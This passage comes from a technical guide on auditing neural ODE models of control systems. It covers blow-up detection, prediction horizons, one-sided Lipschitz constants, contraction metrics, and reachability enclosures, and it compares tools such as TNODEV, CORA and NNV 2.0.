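Loose bounds on the network also shorten the step. For the earlier plant x' = 3x + u with u = −4x, software that bounds the two terms separately over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 gives a maximum speed of 7, when the true maximum is 1. This reduces the longest guaranteed step from x = 0.5 with this box from 0.5 to 0.071. The auditor can detect the problem by sampling f in B and comparing the highest speed found with the bound. If the bound is much higher, the auditor can bound the closed loop as one expression, or divide B into pieces and bound f on each.

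Enclosures can also widen until the test fails, even though every trajectory stays bounded. *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (2016) ran the interval solver CAPD on the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic system, and found that the enclosure blew up after 25 time units. The equations are

x' = σ(y − x), y' = x(ρ − z) − y, z' = xy − βz.

With V = ρx² + σy² + σ(z − 2ρ)², the cubic terms cancel and

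V' = −2σ(ρx² + y² + βz² − 2βρz),

which is negative outside a bounded ellipsoid. No solution can therefore blow up. The same paper warns that rounding can make the existence test fail even at the smallest step. Repeating the run with more digits, or from a narrower starting box, shows whether the arithmetic or the width of the box is to blame.

When a solution really blows up, by contrast, the steps shrink towards zero, their sum approaches a finite time, and ordinary simulations from single states grow along with the boxes. For x' = x², the step length multiplied by the state stays at 1/4.

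| Cause | Accepted steps | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness | Level off at a small constant | An invariant region |
| Loose bounds on f | Lengthen when the bounds improve | Compare with sampled speeds; divide B |
| Wide enclosures or rounding | Shrink, while single simulations stay bounded | Narrower starts, more digits, a Lyapunov function |
| Blow-up | Shrink, while single simulations also grow | A proof of blow-up |

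A pattern of this kind is only evidence of blow-up. To prove it, the auditor can bound the growth from below. In Tan and Platzer's example, starting from (1, 0), s is at least 1 and growing, so s' = 2s(s − 1/4) ≥ 1.5s², and the solution must blow up by t = 2/3.

Another method changes coordinates so that infinity becomes an ordinary point. For x' = x² with x(0) = 1, let y = 1/x. Then y' = −1, so y falls from 1 to 0 at t = 1, when x becomes infinite. *Numerical validation of blow-up solutions of ordinary differential equations* (2016) applies this idea to larger systems by mapping the whole state space into a bounded region. A blow-up then becomes a trajectory that tends to the region's edge, and a Lyapunov function near the edge is used to prove that the trajectory converges to it. *Numerical validation of blow-up solutions with quasi-homogeneous compactifications* (Matsue and Takayasu, 2017)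 extends the method to fields whose coordinates grow at different rates. Both papers obtain rigorous bounds on the blow-up time.

*Computational complexity of solving polynomial differential equations over unbounded domains* (2016) notes that, for polynomial equations, existence up to a given time is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every equation. Zhang and Yap's algorithm always finishes if the solutions exist up to the target time, but the auditor can't know in advance how long that will take.

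The search for a Lyapunov function has the same weakness. In *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) study polynomial vector fields whose terms all have the same degree and ask whether every trajectory settles at the origin. If so, a Lyapunov function of a known algebraic form exists and a systematic search will eventually find it; otherwise the search never ends. They prove that no algorithm can decide the question for every such field, even at degree three, once there are enough state variables.

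An auditor should therefore set a limit on computing time in advance. If the algorithm has reached time 3.2 of a 5-unit mission when the limit expires, the certificate can guarantee that a solution exists up to time 3.2. Without a separate proof of blow-up, it can't establish whether the solution exists for the rest of the mission.

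## Judging how far ahead trajectories can be predicted

A sensor measures the starting state only approximately, so the accuracy of a forecast depends partly on how fast nearby trajectories separate. An auditor who has proved only that a unique solution exists for the whole mission therefore doesn't know how accurately it can be forecast.

### The prediction horizon

By Grönwall's inequality, an error e₀ in the starting state grows to at most e₀e^(Lt) after time t. If the mission tolerates an error of d, the forecast is therefore guaranteed to be good enough until time

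T = ln(d/e₀)/L.

This time is the prediction horizon. It grows only logarithmically with sensor accuracy, so a sensor ten times as accurate adds ln(10)/L, about 2.3/L, however accurate the old one was. In the test case x' = −2x + W tanh(x), with L ≤ 2.89, that is 0.8 time units. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 after 5 time units, the sensor would need to be accurate to 5 × 10⁻⁸.

The guarantee ends at T, but the forecast may stay accurate for much longer. In the test case it stays accurate forever, as a better bound will prove, but in a chaotic system it does fail.

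### Unique trajectories that nobody can forecast

The Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of atmospheric convection, have a finite Lipschitz constant on every bounded region. Their solutions also stay bounded, so each starting point has exactly one trajectory for all future time. With the usual parameters σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the system is chaotic. Small gaps between trajectories grow exponentially on average until they are about as large as the attractor, the set on which the trajectories settle.

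The largest Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average exponential rate at which a tiny gap between two trajectories grows. For a typical Lorenz trajectory it is about 0.91, and its inverse, the Lyapunov time, is about 1.1 time units. At that rate, an error of 0.001 grows to 1 after 7.6 time units. Keeping the error below 1 for 50 time units would require a starting state accurate to 2 × 10⁻²⁰, but ordinary double-precision arithmetic resolves numbers near 10 only to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

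An average growth rate isn't a guarantee, because the rate varies from state to state. Nayanananda and Xie (2026), in *Rollout Scheduling for Chaotic Neural ODEs*, measured the rate from 4,000 states on the Lorenz attractor. Over half a Lyapunov time, its standard deviation was 75% of its mean. The 10% of states with the slowest growth averaged 0.29 over that time, but 1.05 over two Lyapunov times. An auditor who estimated the rate from short runs at those states would get a prediction horizon more than three times too long.

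Learned models also have this limit. Nayanananda and Xie trained 305 neural ODEs on the Lorenz system and two larger chaotic systems. They counted a forecast as valid until its error exceeded 0.3 standard deviations of the data. The better Lorenz models stayed valid for four to five Lyapunov times on average, about as long as a perfect model would with a starting error of 0.003 standard deviations. These models' Lyapunov exponents were within 0.023 of the true value, so they had also reproduced the system's sensitivity to small errors, and more accurate training would extend their horizon only logarithmically. Valid times can also vary widely around an average. *A Weak Penalty Neural ODE for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2025) reports a range of 0.63 to 5.77 Lyapunov times on the Lorenz system.

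Beyond the horizon, a model may still describe the system's typical behaviour correctly. The learned Lorenz model in *A Hybridizable Neural Time Integrator for Stable Autoregressive Forecasting* (2026) diverges from the true trajectory after about one Lyapunov time but stays on the correct attractor. Accurate short forecasts don't guarantee this. *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) found that Lorenz models with small errors on new data can give wrong long-run averages. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic partial differential equation, most of Nayanananda and Xie's model configurations were accurate for about two Lyapunov times, but all 195 long runs grew far beyond the true system's range within 200 Lyapunov times. For times beyond the horizon, an auditor can certify an invariant region instead of a trajectory, which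 limits where the state can be.

### The one-sided Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L does not distinguish trajectories that converge from trajectories that separate, so a prediction horizon calculated from it can be far too short. For x' = −100x, L is 100, and the resulting bound allows an error to grow a hundredfold in 0.046 time units, although errors in this system only shrink.

The one-sided condition that made Filippov solutions unique avoids this loss. The one-sided Lipschitz constant μ is the smallest number for which

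(x − y) · (f(t, x) − f(t, y)) ≤ μ|x − y|²

for all states x, y and all times t under consideration. With u = |x − y|², this gives u' ≤ 2μu, and Grönwall's inequality yields

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ e^(μt)|x(0) − y(0)|.

Since μ always lies between −L and L, this bound is never worse than the old one. If μ is negative, the trajectories converge.

The bound also proves that solutions are unique forward in time, because a gap of zero between two solutions stays zero. This works even without a finite L, as in the draining tank x' = −√x, which has μ = 0. The bound doesn't prove that a solution exists, so that needs another result, such as Peano's theorem. A finite μ in some neighbourhood of each state is enough for uniqueness, and *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009) states this local version for Filippov solutions.

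Even so, *Discontinuous integro-differential equations and sliding mode control* (2025) calls the condition conservative. Suppose x moves at speed 1 below zero and at speed 2 at or above zero. Every trajectory is unique, and the gap between two trajectories never more than doubles. But no finite μ satisfies the condition, because two states on either side of zero separate at speed 1 however close they are.

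### Computing μ from the Jacobian

For a smooth f on a convex region, μ is the largest value that the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian takes there. The logarithmic norm of a matrix A is

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to 0 from above.

Over a very short time h, the linear equation x' = Ax multiplies a gap between two solutions by approximately I + hA, so the logarithmic norm μ(A) is the fastest rate at which a gap can start to grow. According to Higham's *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (2022), Dahlquist and Lozinskii introduced it in 1958 to bound the errors of numerical methods. Despite its name, it isn't a norm, since it can be negative.

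In the Euclidean norm, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part (A + Aᵀ)/2. In the infinity norm, it is the largest row sum when the diagonal entries keep their signs and the other entries are replaced by their absolute values. An auditor can treat ReLU networks the same way, because a theorem cited in *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights* (2023) allows the kinks, where the Jacobian doesn't exist, to be ignored.

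The computer has to bound the eigenvalue from above. *Global, rigorous and realistic bounds for the solution of dissipative differential equations* (Neumaier, 1993) starts from a guess μ₀ and approximately factors μ₀I − (A + Aᵀ)/2 as a matrix times its own transpose. Such a product has no negative eigenvalues, so μ₀ plus a bound on the norm of the factoring error is a certified upper bound on μ(A).

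### The test case over five time units

The symmetric part of the test case's Jacobian is

[[−2, 0.75(d₂ − d₁)], [0.75(d₂ − d₁), −2]],

where d₁ and d₂ are the slopes of tanh, between 0 and 1. Its largest eigenvalue is −2 + 0.75|d₂ − d₁|, which is at most −1.25. Most of the matrix W has cancelled, because W mainly turns the gap between two states without stretching it.

| Quantity used | Value | Bound on the growth of a gap over 5 time units |
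|---|---|---|
| L | 2.89 | 1.8 million |
| μ, infinity norm | −0.5 | 0.08 |
| μ, Euclidean norm | −1.25 | 0.002 |

So an error of 0.001 in the starting state shrinks to at most 0.000002, and the prediction horizon is infinite. The infinity norm gives a weaker result because its formula takes absolute values, which removes the cancellation. But it takes less computation for large networks, and *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (2021) derives contraction rates in such norms for networks of the same form as the test case.

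The auditor can improve the bound further by using a smaller region. The origin is a trajectory, so every trajectory that starts within distance 1 of it comes within 0.5 after at most ln(2)/1.25 = 0.55 time units, and stays there. Within 0.5 of the origin, the slopes of tanh differ by at most 0.214, so μ ≤ −1.84. Two trajectories that start within 1 of the origin are therefore at most 0.00014 times as far apart after 5 time units as they were at the start.

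A negative μ also improves the earlier bound on the solver's error. Neumaier proves that if the solver starts from an exact state and each step adds an error of at most r, the total error never exceeds r/(1 − e^(μh)). For Euler's method from (1, 0) with h = 0.1, r is at most 0.061, so the total error is at most 0.52 at all times. The bound based on L was 5.6 after one time unit. Certifying an error of 0.01 now takes about 500 steps per time unit instead of 5,600.

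None of this carries over automatically to a sampled controller. For example, the plant x' = 3x + u with u = −4x has μ = −1 under continuous feedback. But if the controller holds its output for a period δ, each period multiplies the gap between two trajectories by (4 − e^(3δ))/3. When δ is above 0.65, this factor is below −1, so the gap grows.

### What μ can't fix

In a chaotic system, a tighter bound can extend the prediction horizon only by a limited amount. The Jacobian of the Lorenz equations at the origin is [[−10, 10, 0], [28, −1, 0], [0, 0, −8/3]]. On any region that contains the origin, the Lipschitz constant must be at least the norm of this matrix, and the one-sided Lipschitz constant must be at least its logarithmic norm.

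| Rate for the Lorenz system | Value | Time for an error to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| L, region containing the origin | at least 30.1 | at most 0.23 |
| μ, same region | at least 14.0 | at most 0.49 |
| Largest exponent of any trajectory | 11.8 | 0.58 |
| Exponent of a typical trajectory | 0.91 | 7.6 |

The third row comes from averaging. At any moment, a tiny gap that points in direction z grows at the rate z · Df(x)z. The constant μ is the largest value of this rate over all states and directions, while the Lyapunov exponent is its average along one trajectory. Oeri and Goluskin (2022), in *Convex computation of maximal Lyapunov exponents*, bound the average by searching for a function V(x, z) such that

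z · Df(x)z + V' ≤ B

for all states and directions, where V' is the rate of change of V along the motion. Integrating over time T shows that the gap grows by at most e^(BT), times a constant that depends on the range of V. For the Lorenz system the worst trajectory is the one that sits at the origin, where the largest eigenvalue is 11.8. A guarantee for every start has to allow for it, so no such guarantee can use the typical rate of 0.91.

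The search works for polynomial equations with few variables. *Computation of attractor dimension and maximal sums of Lyapunov exponents* (Parker and Goluskin, 2025) extends it to sums of exponents, which describe how areas and volumes grow, and gives bounds accurate to several digits.

### Contraction metrics

A system can also converge even if its Euclidean μ isn't negative. All trajectories of the damped oscillator x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ − x₂ spiral into the origin, but μ = 0. Whenever a system contains the equation x₁' = x₂, the symmetric part of its Jacobian has a zero on the diagonal, so μ, the largest eigenvalue of that symmetric part, can't be negative. Mechanical systems usually contain such an equation, because velocity is the rate of change of position.

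The remedy, as in NodeREN, is to measure distance with a positive definite matrix P, so that a vector v has length √(vᵀPv). With this length, μ is the smallest number for which PA + AᵀP − 2μP has no positive eigenvalue at any state, where A is the Jacobian. For the oscillator and P = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], PA + AᵀP equals −P exactly, so μ = −1/2. The eigenvalues of P are 1 and 3, which gives, in ordinary distance,

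|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ √3 e^(−t/2)|x(0) − y(0)|.

The factor √3 allows for temporary growth before the gap shrinks.

A contraction metric goes further and lets the matrix M(x) depend on the state. It proves a contraction rate λ if

M' + AᵀM + MA + 2λM

has no positive eigenvalue at any state in the region, where M' is the rate of change of M along the trajectory. If the eigenvalues of M lie between a and b, the gap between neighbouring trajectories is at most √(b/a) e^(−λt) times its initial size. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, list the consequences of a negative μ. An equation that doesn't depend on time, for example, has exactly one resting state, and every trajectory converges to it. The resting state may still be unsafe: x' = 10 − x brings every start to 10, whether or not 10 is allowed.

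### Certifying a metric by computer

Preciado's *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (November 2026) tested a method that learns M and then proves that it satisfies the condition. A learner adjusts M until the condition holds with some margin at sampled states. For the planar polynomial system and the pendulum, a verifier then checks a fine grid and uses a Lipschitz bound on the largest eigenvalue to cover the states in between, rounding every result in the safe direction. If the check fails, the method adds the worst grid points to the training data and trains M again. For the other two systems, the verifier instead divides the region into smaller and smaller boxes.

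| System | Range of each variable | Rate λ | Certified runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁' = −x₁, x₂' = −x₂ + x₁², polynomial metric | −2 to 2 | 0.4 | 19 |
| Same system, neural metric | −2 to 2 | 0.4 | 13 |
| Damped pendulum | −1 to 1 | 0.2 | 19 |
| Polynomial system with three variables | −1 to 1 | 0.4 | 11 |
| Two-machine power system | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Two-machine power system | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
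| Two-machine power system | −0.75 to 0.75 | 0.05 | 0 |

A failed run doesn't prove that the system fails to contract. When Preciado gave the verifier eight times as many boxes, two of the rejected metrics for the middle power-system region passed without further training.

An auditor should try a constant matrix first. In the Euclidean norm, the first system has μ = 1 on its region, but Preciado shows that the diagonal matrix with entries 12 and 1 certifies it at the same rate as the learned metrics. A constant matrix also certifies the smallest power-system region. For the pendulum, x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −sin(x₁) − x₂, the oscillator's matrix P is enough. With c = cos(x₁), the matrix to check at λ = 0.2 is

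[[0.8 − 2c, 1.4 − 2c], [1.4 − 2c, −1.2]].

Its entries are linear in c, so checking c = 0.54 and c = 1 is enough. Both eigenvalues are negative in each case. This certificate has a factor of √3, so it proves that gaps are below their initial size after 2.7 time units. A representative learned metric for the pendulum has a factor of 4.7 and a rate of 0.22, and proves this only after 7 time units.

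All these certificates are local. To apply one to two trajectories with different starting points, the auditor has to connect those points by a curve and prove that every trajectory starting on it, not just the original two, stays in the verified region. A convex invariant set meets this requirement, but the square in the first row isn't invariant because at (2, 2), x₂ rises at speed 2 and the state leaves through the top. For the power system, Preciado used an energy function to find an invariant set inside each box.

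### The gap between the learned model and the plant

So far both trajectories have followed the same equation. Now let x follow the learned field f and let y follow the real plant's field g, and suppose that f and g differ by at most ε along y. Write w for the distance |x − y|. Adding and subtracting f(y) gives

w w' = (x − y) · (f(x) − f(y)) + (x − y) · (f(y) − g(y)) ≤ μw² + εw.

So w' ≤ μw + ε, and therefore

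w(t) ≤ e^(μt)w(0) + (ε/μ)(e^(μt) − 1).

If μ = 0, the second term is εt. In the test case μ = −1.25, so if the initial state is exact, the error always stays below ε/1.25 = 0.8ε. The earlier bound, which has L in place of μ, reaches about 640,000ε after 5 time units. Davydov and Bullo give the same kind of bound for a contracting system with a disturbed input.

If μ is positive, model error can make a good sensor pointless. The horizon becomes

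T = (1/μ) ln((d + ε/μ)/(e₀ + ε/μ)).

With μ = 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a starting error of 0.001, a perfect model has a horizon of 4.6. A model error of ε = 0.01 reduces this to 2.3, and eliminating the starting error with a perfect sensor would raise it only to 2.4.

The real trajectory has to stay in the region where the bound ε holds. For the test case, the auditor can prove this from the error bound itself, which keeps the error at or below the larger of e₀ and 0.8ε. If all states within that distance of the predicted trajectory lie in the interior of the region, the real trajectory can't reach the boundary, because the error bound would still apply at the moment it arrived.

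### Where ε has to come from

The Picard–Lindelöf theorem can't supply ε, because its conditions concern only f. A network can satisfy them and still model the plant inaccurately. To find ε, the auditor needs measurements, physical knowledge or, usually, both.

If someone measures the plant's velocity exactly at a grid of states, the model's error between those states can rise by up to (L_f + L_g) times the distance to the nearest measurement, where L_f and L_g are the Lipschitz constants of the learned and real fields. The weights give L_f, but finitely many measurements can't bound L_g, so a bound on L_g has to come from physics. With L_f = 2.89 and L_g = 3, a grid spacing of 0.1 in the plane adds 0.42 to ε. Reducing this addition to 0.01 takes about 170,000 measurements per unit square.

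Physics alone is sometimes enough to bound ε. If a car model omits the air drag term 0.0001v² and the speed v stays between 0 and 40, the omission adds at most 0.16 to ε.

A small ε keeps the real trajectory near the predicted one, but it doesn't guarantee that real trajectories converge to each other. For example, the model x' = −x and the plant x' = −x + 0.001 sin(2000x) differ by at most 0.001, and the model has μ = −1. Near zero, however, the plant's velocity has slope +1, so trajectories on opposite sides of zero separate and settle 0.0019 apart.

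The auditor also needs a bound on the difference between the model's Jacobian and the plant's to transfer a contraction certificate to the plant. Preciado shows how to subtract both errors from the margin by which the model passed its check. In one test, a polynomial model fitted to 300 noiseless samples passed with a margin of 0.005. The two errors totaled 0.0047, including 0.0041 from the Jacobian, so the certificate transferred. However, Preciado could compute the errors over the whole region only because the true equation was known.

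## Enclosing the trajectories from a whole set of starting states

A safety audit usually concerns a set of starting states, because a system can start anywhere in its operating range and a sensor measures its state only approximately. In the test case x' = −2x + W tanh(x), suppose a sensor places the start within 0.1 of (1, 0) in each coordinate. The auditor wants to know whether x₂ is above −0.3 at time 1 for every start in this square.

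Simulations can show that the requirement fails by finding a starting state that violates it. This search is called falsification. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, count it among the weaker checks because it finds bugs well but guarantees nothing when it finds none. Lipschitz constants alone don't show whether the requirement holds either. L and μ limit how far apart two trajectories can get, but they don't determine where the trajectories go. For example, adding a constant to f moves every trajectory but leaves L and μ unchanged.

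If the enclosure at a given time contains no unsafe state, no trajectory from the starting set is unsafe at that time. If it does contain one, either a trajectory reaches it or the enclosure is too wide. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, label these two outcomes PROVEN and UNKNOWN, and point out that UNKNOWN carries no information about safety. A robot can be safe at the start and end of a mission and still hit an obstacle on the way, so to cover the whole mission the auditor needs a tube, which encloses the states at all times in an interval.

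### Balls

The simplest enclosure is a ball around one simulated trajectory. If every start lies within r of the central one, then by Grönwall's inequality every trajectory stays within re^(Lt) of the central trajectory, and also within re^(μt). In the test case, the corners of the square are 0.142 from its centre, and the central trajectory reaches (0.02, −0.13) at time 1. With L = 2.89 the radius is then about 2.5, so x₂ could be as low as −2.7. With μ = −1.25 the radius is 0.041, so x₂ is at least −0.18 and the answer is yes. The auditor has to add the solver's error for the central trajectory to either radius.

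A ball fits the set of starting states badly when the variables have very different ranges. In the cruise-control benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 and a speed between 32 and 32.2. A ball containing these states has a radius of at least 10, so it also contains speeds from 22 to 42. Rescaling the variables helps at the start, but the ball still grows at the same rate in every direction.

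### Boxes and mixed monotonicity

A box has a separate interval for each variable. The verifier TNODEV carries boxes forward by a method called continuous-time mixed monotonicity, which Sayed and colleagues describe in three steps:

1. Find a rough tube that contains all the trajectories, and bound each entry of the Jacobian over it.
2. Build a function g(x, y) of two states, with g(x, x) = f(x). Its i-th component must not fall when any other coordinate of x rises, and must not rise when a coordinate of y rises.
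3. Let l and u be the lower and upper corners of the box. Solve l' = g(l, u) and u' = g(u, l) together, starting from the corners of the starting box.

Every trajectory that starts in the box then stays between l(t) and u(t). The second step depends on the signs of the Jacobian's off-diagonal entries. xⱼ can stay in fᵢ if fᵢ never falls as xⱼ rises, but yⱼ must replace it if fᵢ never rises. If the slope varies between, say, −0.2 and 1, adding 0.2(xⱼ − yⱼ) to fᵢ(x) gives the required behaviour but widens the box.

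In the test case, x₁' never falls as x₂ rises, and x₂' never rises as x₁ rises. The four equations are therefore

l₁' = −2l₁ + 1.5 tanh(l₂), u₁' = −2u₁ + 1.5 tanh(u₂),

l₂' = −2l₂ − 1.5 tanh(u₁), u₂' = −2u₂ − 1.5 tanh(l₁).

No trajectory escapes the box. If one touches the lower edge x₂ = l₂, its x₁ is at most u₁, so its velocity x₂' = −2l₂ − 1.5 tanh(x₁) is at least l₂', and it can't fall below the moving edge. The same argument works for the other three edges. Starting from the square around (1, 0), the box at time 1 runs from −0.04 to 0.08 in x₁ and from −0.19 to −0.07 in x₂, so the answer is again yes.

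The method is fast because it solves one system of 2n equations instead of running infinitely many simulations. However, TNODEV gets the rough tube for the first step from another tool, CORA, and the TNODEV paper omits this when listing the computation a call requires. TNODEV also solves the 2n equations with an ordinary numerical solver, so a strict proof needs a bound on that solver's error.

### The wrapping effect

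In the test case, the box from mixed monotonicity shrinks more slowly than the set it encloses. Near the origin, gaps between trajectories shrink like e^(−2t), but the width of the box shrinks only like e^(−0.5t). The difference comes from the wrapping effect, the repeated widening of the box as W rotates the set. A rotated square no longer fits in a box of the same size with horizontal and vertical sides, so the method encloses it in a larger box and then treats every state in that box as reachable.

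The widening caused by repeatedly enclosing the set in a box is worst when nothing counteracts it. The equation x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ rotates every state around the origin and returns it to its starting point after a full turn. If a method re-encloses the set in a box after every eighth of a turn, each step widens the box by a factor of √2, and a full turn widens it 16-fold. As the steps get smaller, the full-turn factor rises toward e^(2π), about 535, which is exactly the factor mixed monotonicity gives. An enclosing ball doesn't widen, because rotation leaves its radius unchanged.

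### Zonotopes, star sets and Taylor models

Other shapes can turn with the flow. A zonotope is the set of points

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₖgₖ, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are its generators. A linear map sends a zonotope to another zonotope, and the tool only has to map the centre and the generators. The rotation above therefore causes no widening. For a nonlinear function, the tool uses a linear one and adds a generator for the error. Between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, tanh(x) differs from 0.943x by less than 0.01. The generators accumulate, and tools merge them from time to time, which brings back some widening.

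A star set has the same form as a zonotope, but its coefficients can satisfy any chosen linear inequalities. This helps with ReLU networks because splitting a star set where a unit's input is zero produces two star sets, whereas the halves of a split zonotope are usually not zonotopes. However, the tool has to solve a linear program to find a variable's range.

A Taylor model represents the state at time t as a polynomial in the starting state plus a remainder interval. The earlier Picard iterate for x' = −2x, multiplied by x₀, is such a polynomial, and the interval must contain its error. The tool proves that it does with a version of the earlier box test. Polynomial zonotopes combine zonotopes and Taylor models by allowing products of the coefficients βᵢ, so they can represent curved sets.

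| Shape | What maps it exactly | Main source of widening |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Rotations | One growth rate for all directions |
| Box | Stretching along the axes | Rotation |
| Zonotope | Linear maps | Nonlinear terms, merging of generators |
| Star set | Linear maps, cuts by a plane | Nonlinear terms other than ReLU |
| Taylor model, polynomial zonotope | Polynomials, up to a chosen degree | Remainders on wide sets |

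Sayed and colleagues compared one call of TNODEV with one call each of CORA, which used zonotopes, and NNV 2.0, a neural-network verifier that uses star sets. They tested two neural ODEs, a planar one whose trajectories spiral and a five-variable one of the same form as the test case. The width in the table is the side length of a cube with the same volume as the enclosure.

| Tool | Spiral: width | Time (s) | Five variables: width | Time (s) |
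|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNODEV | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.32 |
| NNV 2.0 | 0.51 | 4.20 | 0.040 | 2.16 |
| CORA | 0.47 | 24.99 | 0.022 | 12.34 |

On the spiral, rotation enlarges the box by a factor of four. The second system's reachable set is close to a box, so boxes enclose it tightly. The widths for NNV 2.0 overstate the size of its star sets, because Sayed and colleagues measured the smallest box around each one.

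The Taylor series of tanh(x) at zero converges only for |x| < π/2, because the function becomes infinite at the imaginary points ±iπ/2. For tanh(100x), the series converges only for |x| < π/200 ≈ 0.0157. On a set that extends further than this from zero, raising the degree eventually makes the approximation worse. Steep units near their switching point are therefore the hardest case for Taylor expansions, and a controller's decisions depend on these units.

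Xie and Alanwar avoid the limit with Chebyshev polynomials, which they fit to the whole interval instead of one point. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, their degree-10 Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide as the true range, while the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide. In closed loops, switching from Taylor to Chebyshev enclosures changed some results from UNKNOWN to PROVEN. The switch makes no difference for polynomial systems, where both methods returned identical sets in 280 paired runs. Their certificates apply to a discrete-time map, so certifying the differential equation also requires a bound on the discretisation error.

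### Splitting the starting set: TNODEV

All of these methods give tighter results on smaller starting sets. TNODEV, which Sayed and colleagues released in June 2026, uses this to make up for the looseness of boxes. It first simulates trajectories from the corners, the centre and random points of the starting box, and reports FALSIFIED if one violates the requirement. Otherwise it encloses the trajectories from the whole box. If the enclosure isn't safe, it cuts the starting box in two and tries each half separately, cutting again where needed. It reports SAFE once it has proved every piece safe, and UNKNOWN if it runs out of time or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

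Which side of the box to cut matters a great deal. Sayed and colleagues tested three rules on six benchmarks, with limits of 5,000 rounds and two hours. The first rule cuts the widest side. The second multiplies each side's width by the largest Jacobian entry for that variable and cuts the side with the largest product. The third estimates how the size of the enclosure changes as the box moves, which requires computing one extra enclosure per variable for every cut.

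| Benchmark | Variables | Widest side: time, pieces | Jacobian rule: time, pieces | Third rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | 6.8 s, 16 | 6.5 s, 15 | Unknown |
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 15.6 s, 3 | 10.8 s, 2 | Safe |
| Five-variable network | 5 | 53.8 s, 9 | 34.5 s, 5 | Safe |
| Cart-pole | 12 | 2.7 min, 1,019 | 56 s, 32 | Unknown |
| Cruise control, linear | 8 | 4.8 min, 8 | 2.7 min, 4 | Unknown |
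| Cruise control, nonlinear | 8 | 20.0 min, 21 | 29.6 min, 19 | Unknown |

TNODEV thus proved safety in 14 of the 18 runs, and all four failures came from the third rule. For the cart-pole, 32 pieces were enough, which is encouraging because halving every side of a 12-dimensional box would produce 4,096. But the cart-pole's starting box was only 0.0002 wide in each variable, so the result is little evidence about starting sets of practical size. TNODEV's basic definition of safety also covers only the state at the final time. An auditor who needs safety throughout the mission has to check that the specification requires it, as the cruise-control specification does.

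### Boxes against star sets on images

The second TNODEV experiment used two classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each contains a linear neural ODE between ordinary network layers. The ODE has 676 state variables in the smaller classifier and 1,690 in the larger. The task was to prove that changing every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 255 can't change the predicted digit.

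| Classifier | Tool | Images proved, out of 50 | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | NNV 2.0 | 49 | 10.83 |
| Smaller | TNODEV, fast mode | 29 | 2.20 |
| Larger | NNV 2.0 | 50 | 166.4 |
| Larger | TNODEV, fast mode | 30 | 0.83 |

TNODEV was 200 times faster on the larger classifier and 5 times faster on the smaller one. Neither tool split the starting set. TNODEV didn't use mixed monotonicity, because that method had verified no images when every pixel could change. Instead, it used the linear ODE's exact solution, x(t) = Mx(0) + c, where a matrix exponential gives M and c, to compute the smallest box containing every state reachable at time t from the starting box. NNV 2.0 handled the layers before and after the ODE for both tools.

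The experiment therefore compares boxes with star sets on a linear map, where star sets are exact. The output boxes were seven to eight times wider than the input boxes. When pixels could change by up to 1 instead of 0.5, TNODEV verified only 1 of 50 images on each classifier, while NNV 2.0 still verified 49 on one and 50 on the other.

An auditor can run TNODEV first, then run NNV 2.0 on the images that TNODEV fails to prove. On the larger classifier, TNODEV would prove 30 images in 41 seconds and leave 20. At NNV 2.0's average time per image, the total would be about 56 minutes, compared with 139 minutes for NNV 2.0 alone.

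### What a confidence level assures

*On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR), that avoids the wrapping effect but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. SLR starts from a ball of states and looks for the trajectory that ends furthest from the central one at a chosen time. That distance gives the radius of an enclosing ellipsoid. For each new time, SLR goes back to the starting ball, so errors don't build up from one enclosure to the next. It only needs to search the ball's surface, because trajectories of a Lipschitz equation never merge and the surface therefore maps to the surface of the reachable set.

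SLR samples random starts on the surface and improves them by gradient descent. Let D be the largest distance found so far, and d the distance for one sample. The user chooses a factor k, such as 1.1, by which to enlarge the result. If nearby trajectories separate by at most a factor of λ, no start within

(kD − d)/λ

of the sample can end further away than kD. With D = 1, d = 0.8, k = 1.1 and λ = 2, this clears every start within 0.15. SLR continues until the probability that some cleared patch contains the worst start reaches the chosen confidence level.

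That probability is over the random samples. At 99% confidence, at least 99 in 100 runs of the algorithm give a radius kD that covers every trajectory. In the other runs, some trajectories may escape, and the output doesn't show whether this has happened. The confidence level does not measure the share of trajectories inside the ellipsoid or the chance of an accident. The algorithm as printed returns D, so the auditor has to enlarge it to kD.

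Gruenbacher and colleagues apply the confidence level to the whole tube, but their algorithm establishes it separately at each time. With fresh samples at 100 times and 99% confidence at each, the guaranteed confidence for all 100 together is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To get 99% overall, the user needs 99.99% at each time, which takes about twice as many samples. The ellipsoids also don't bound the trajectories between those times.

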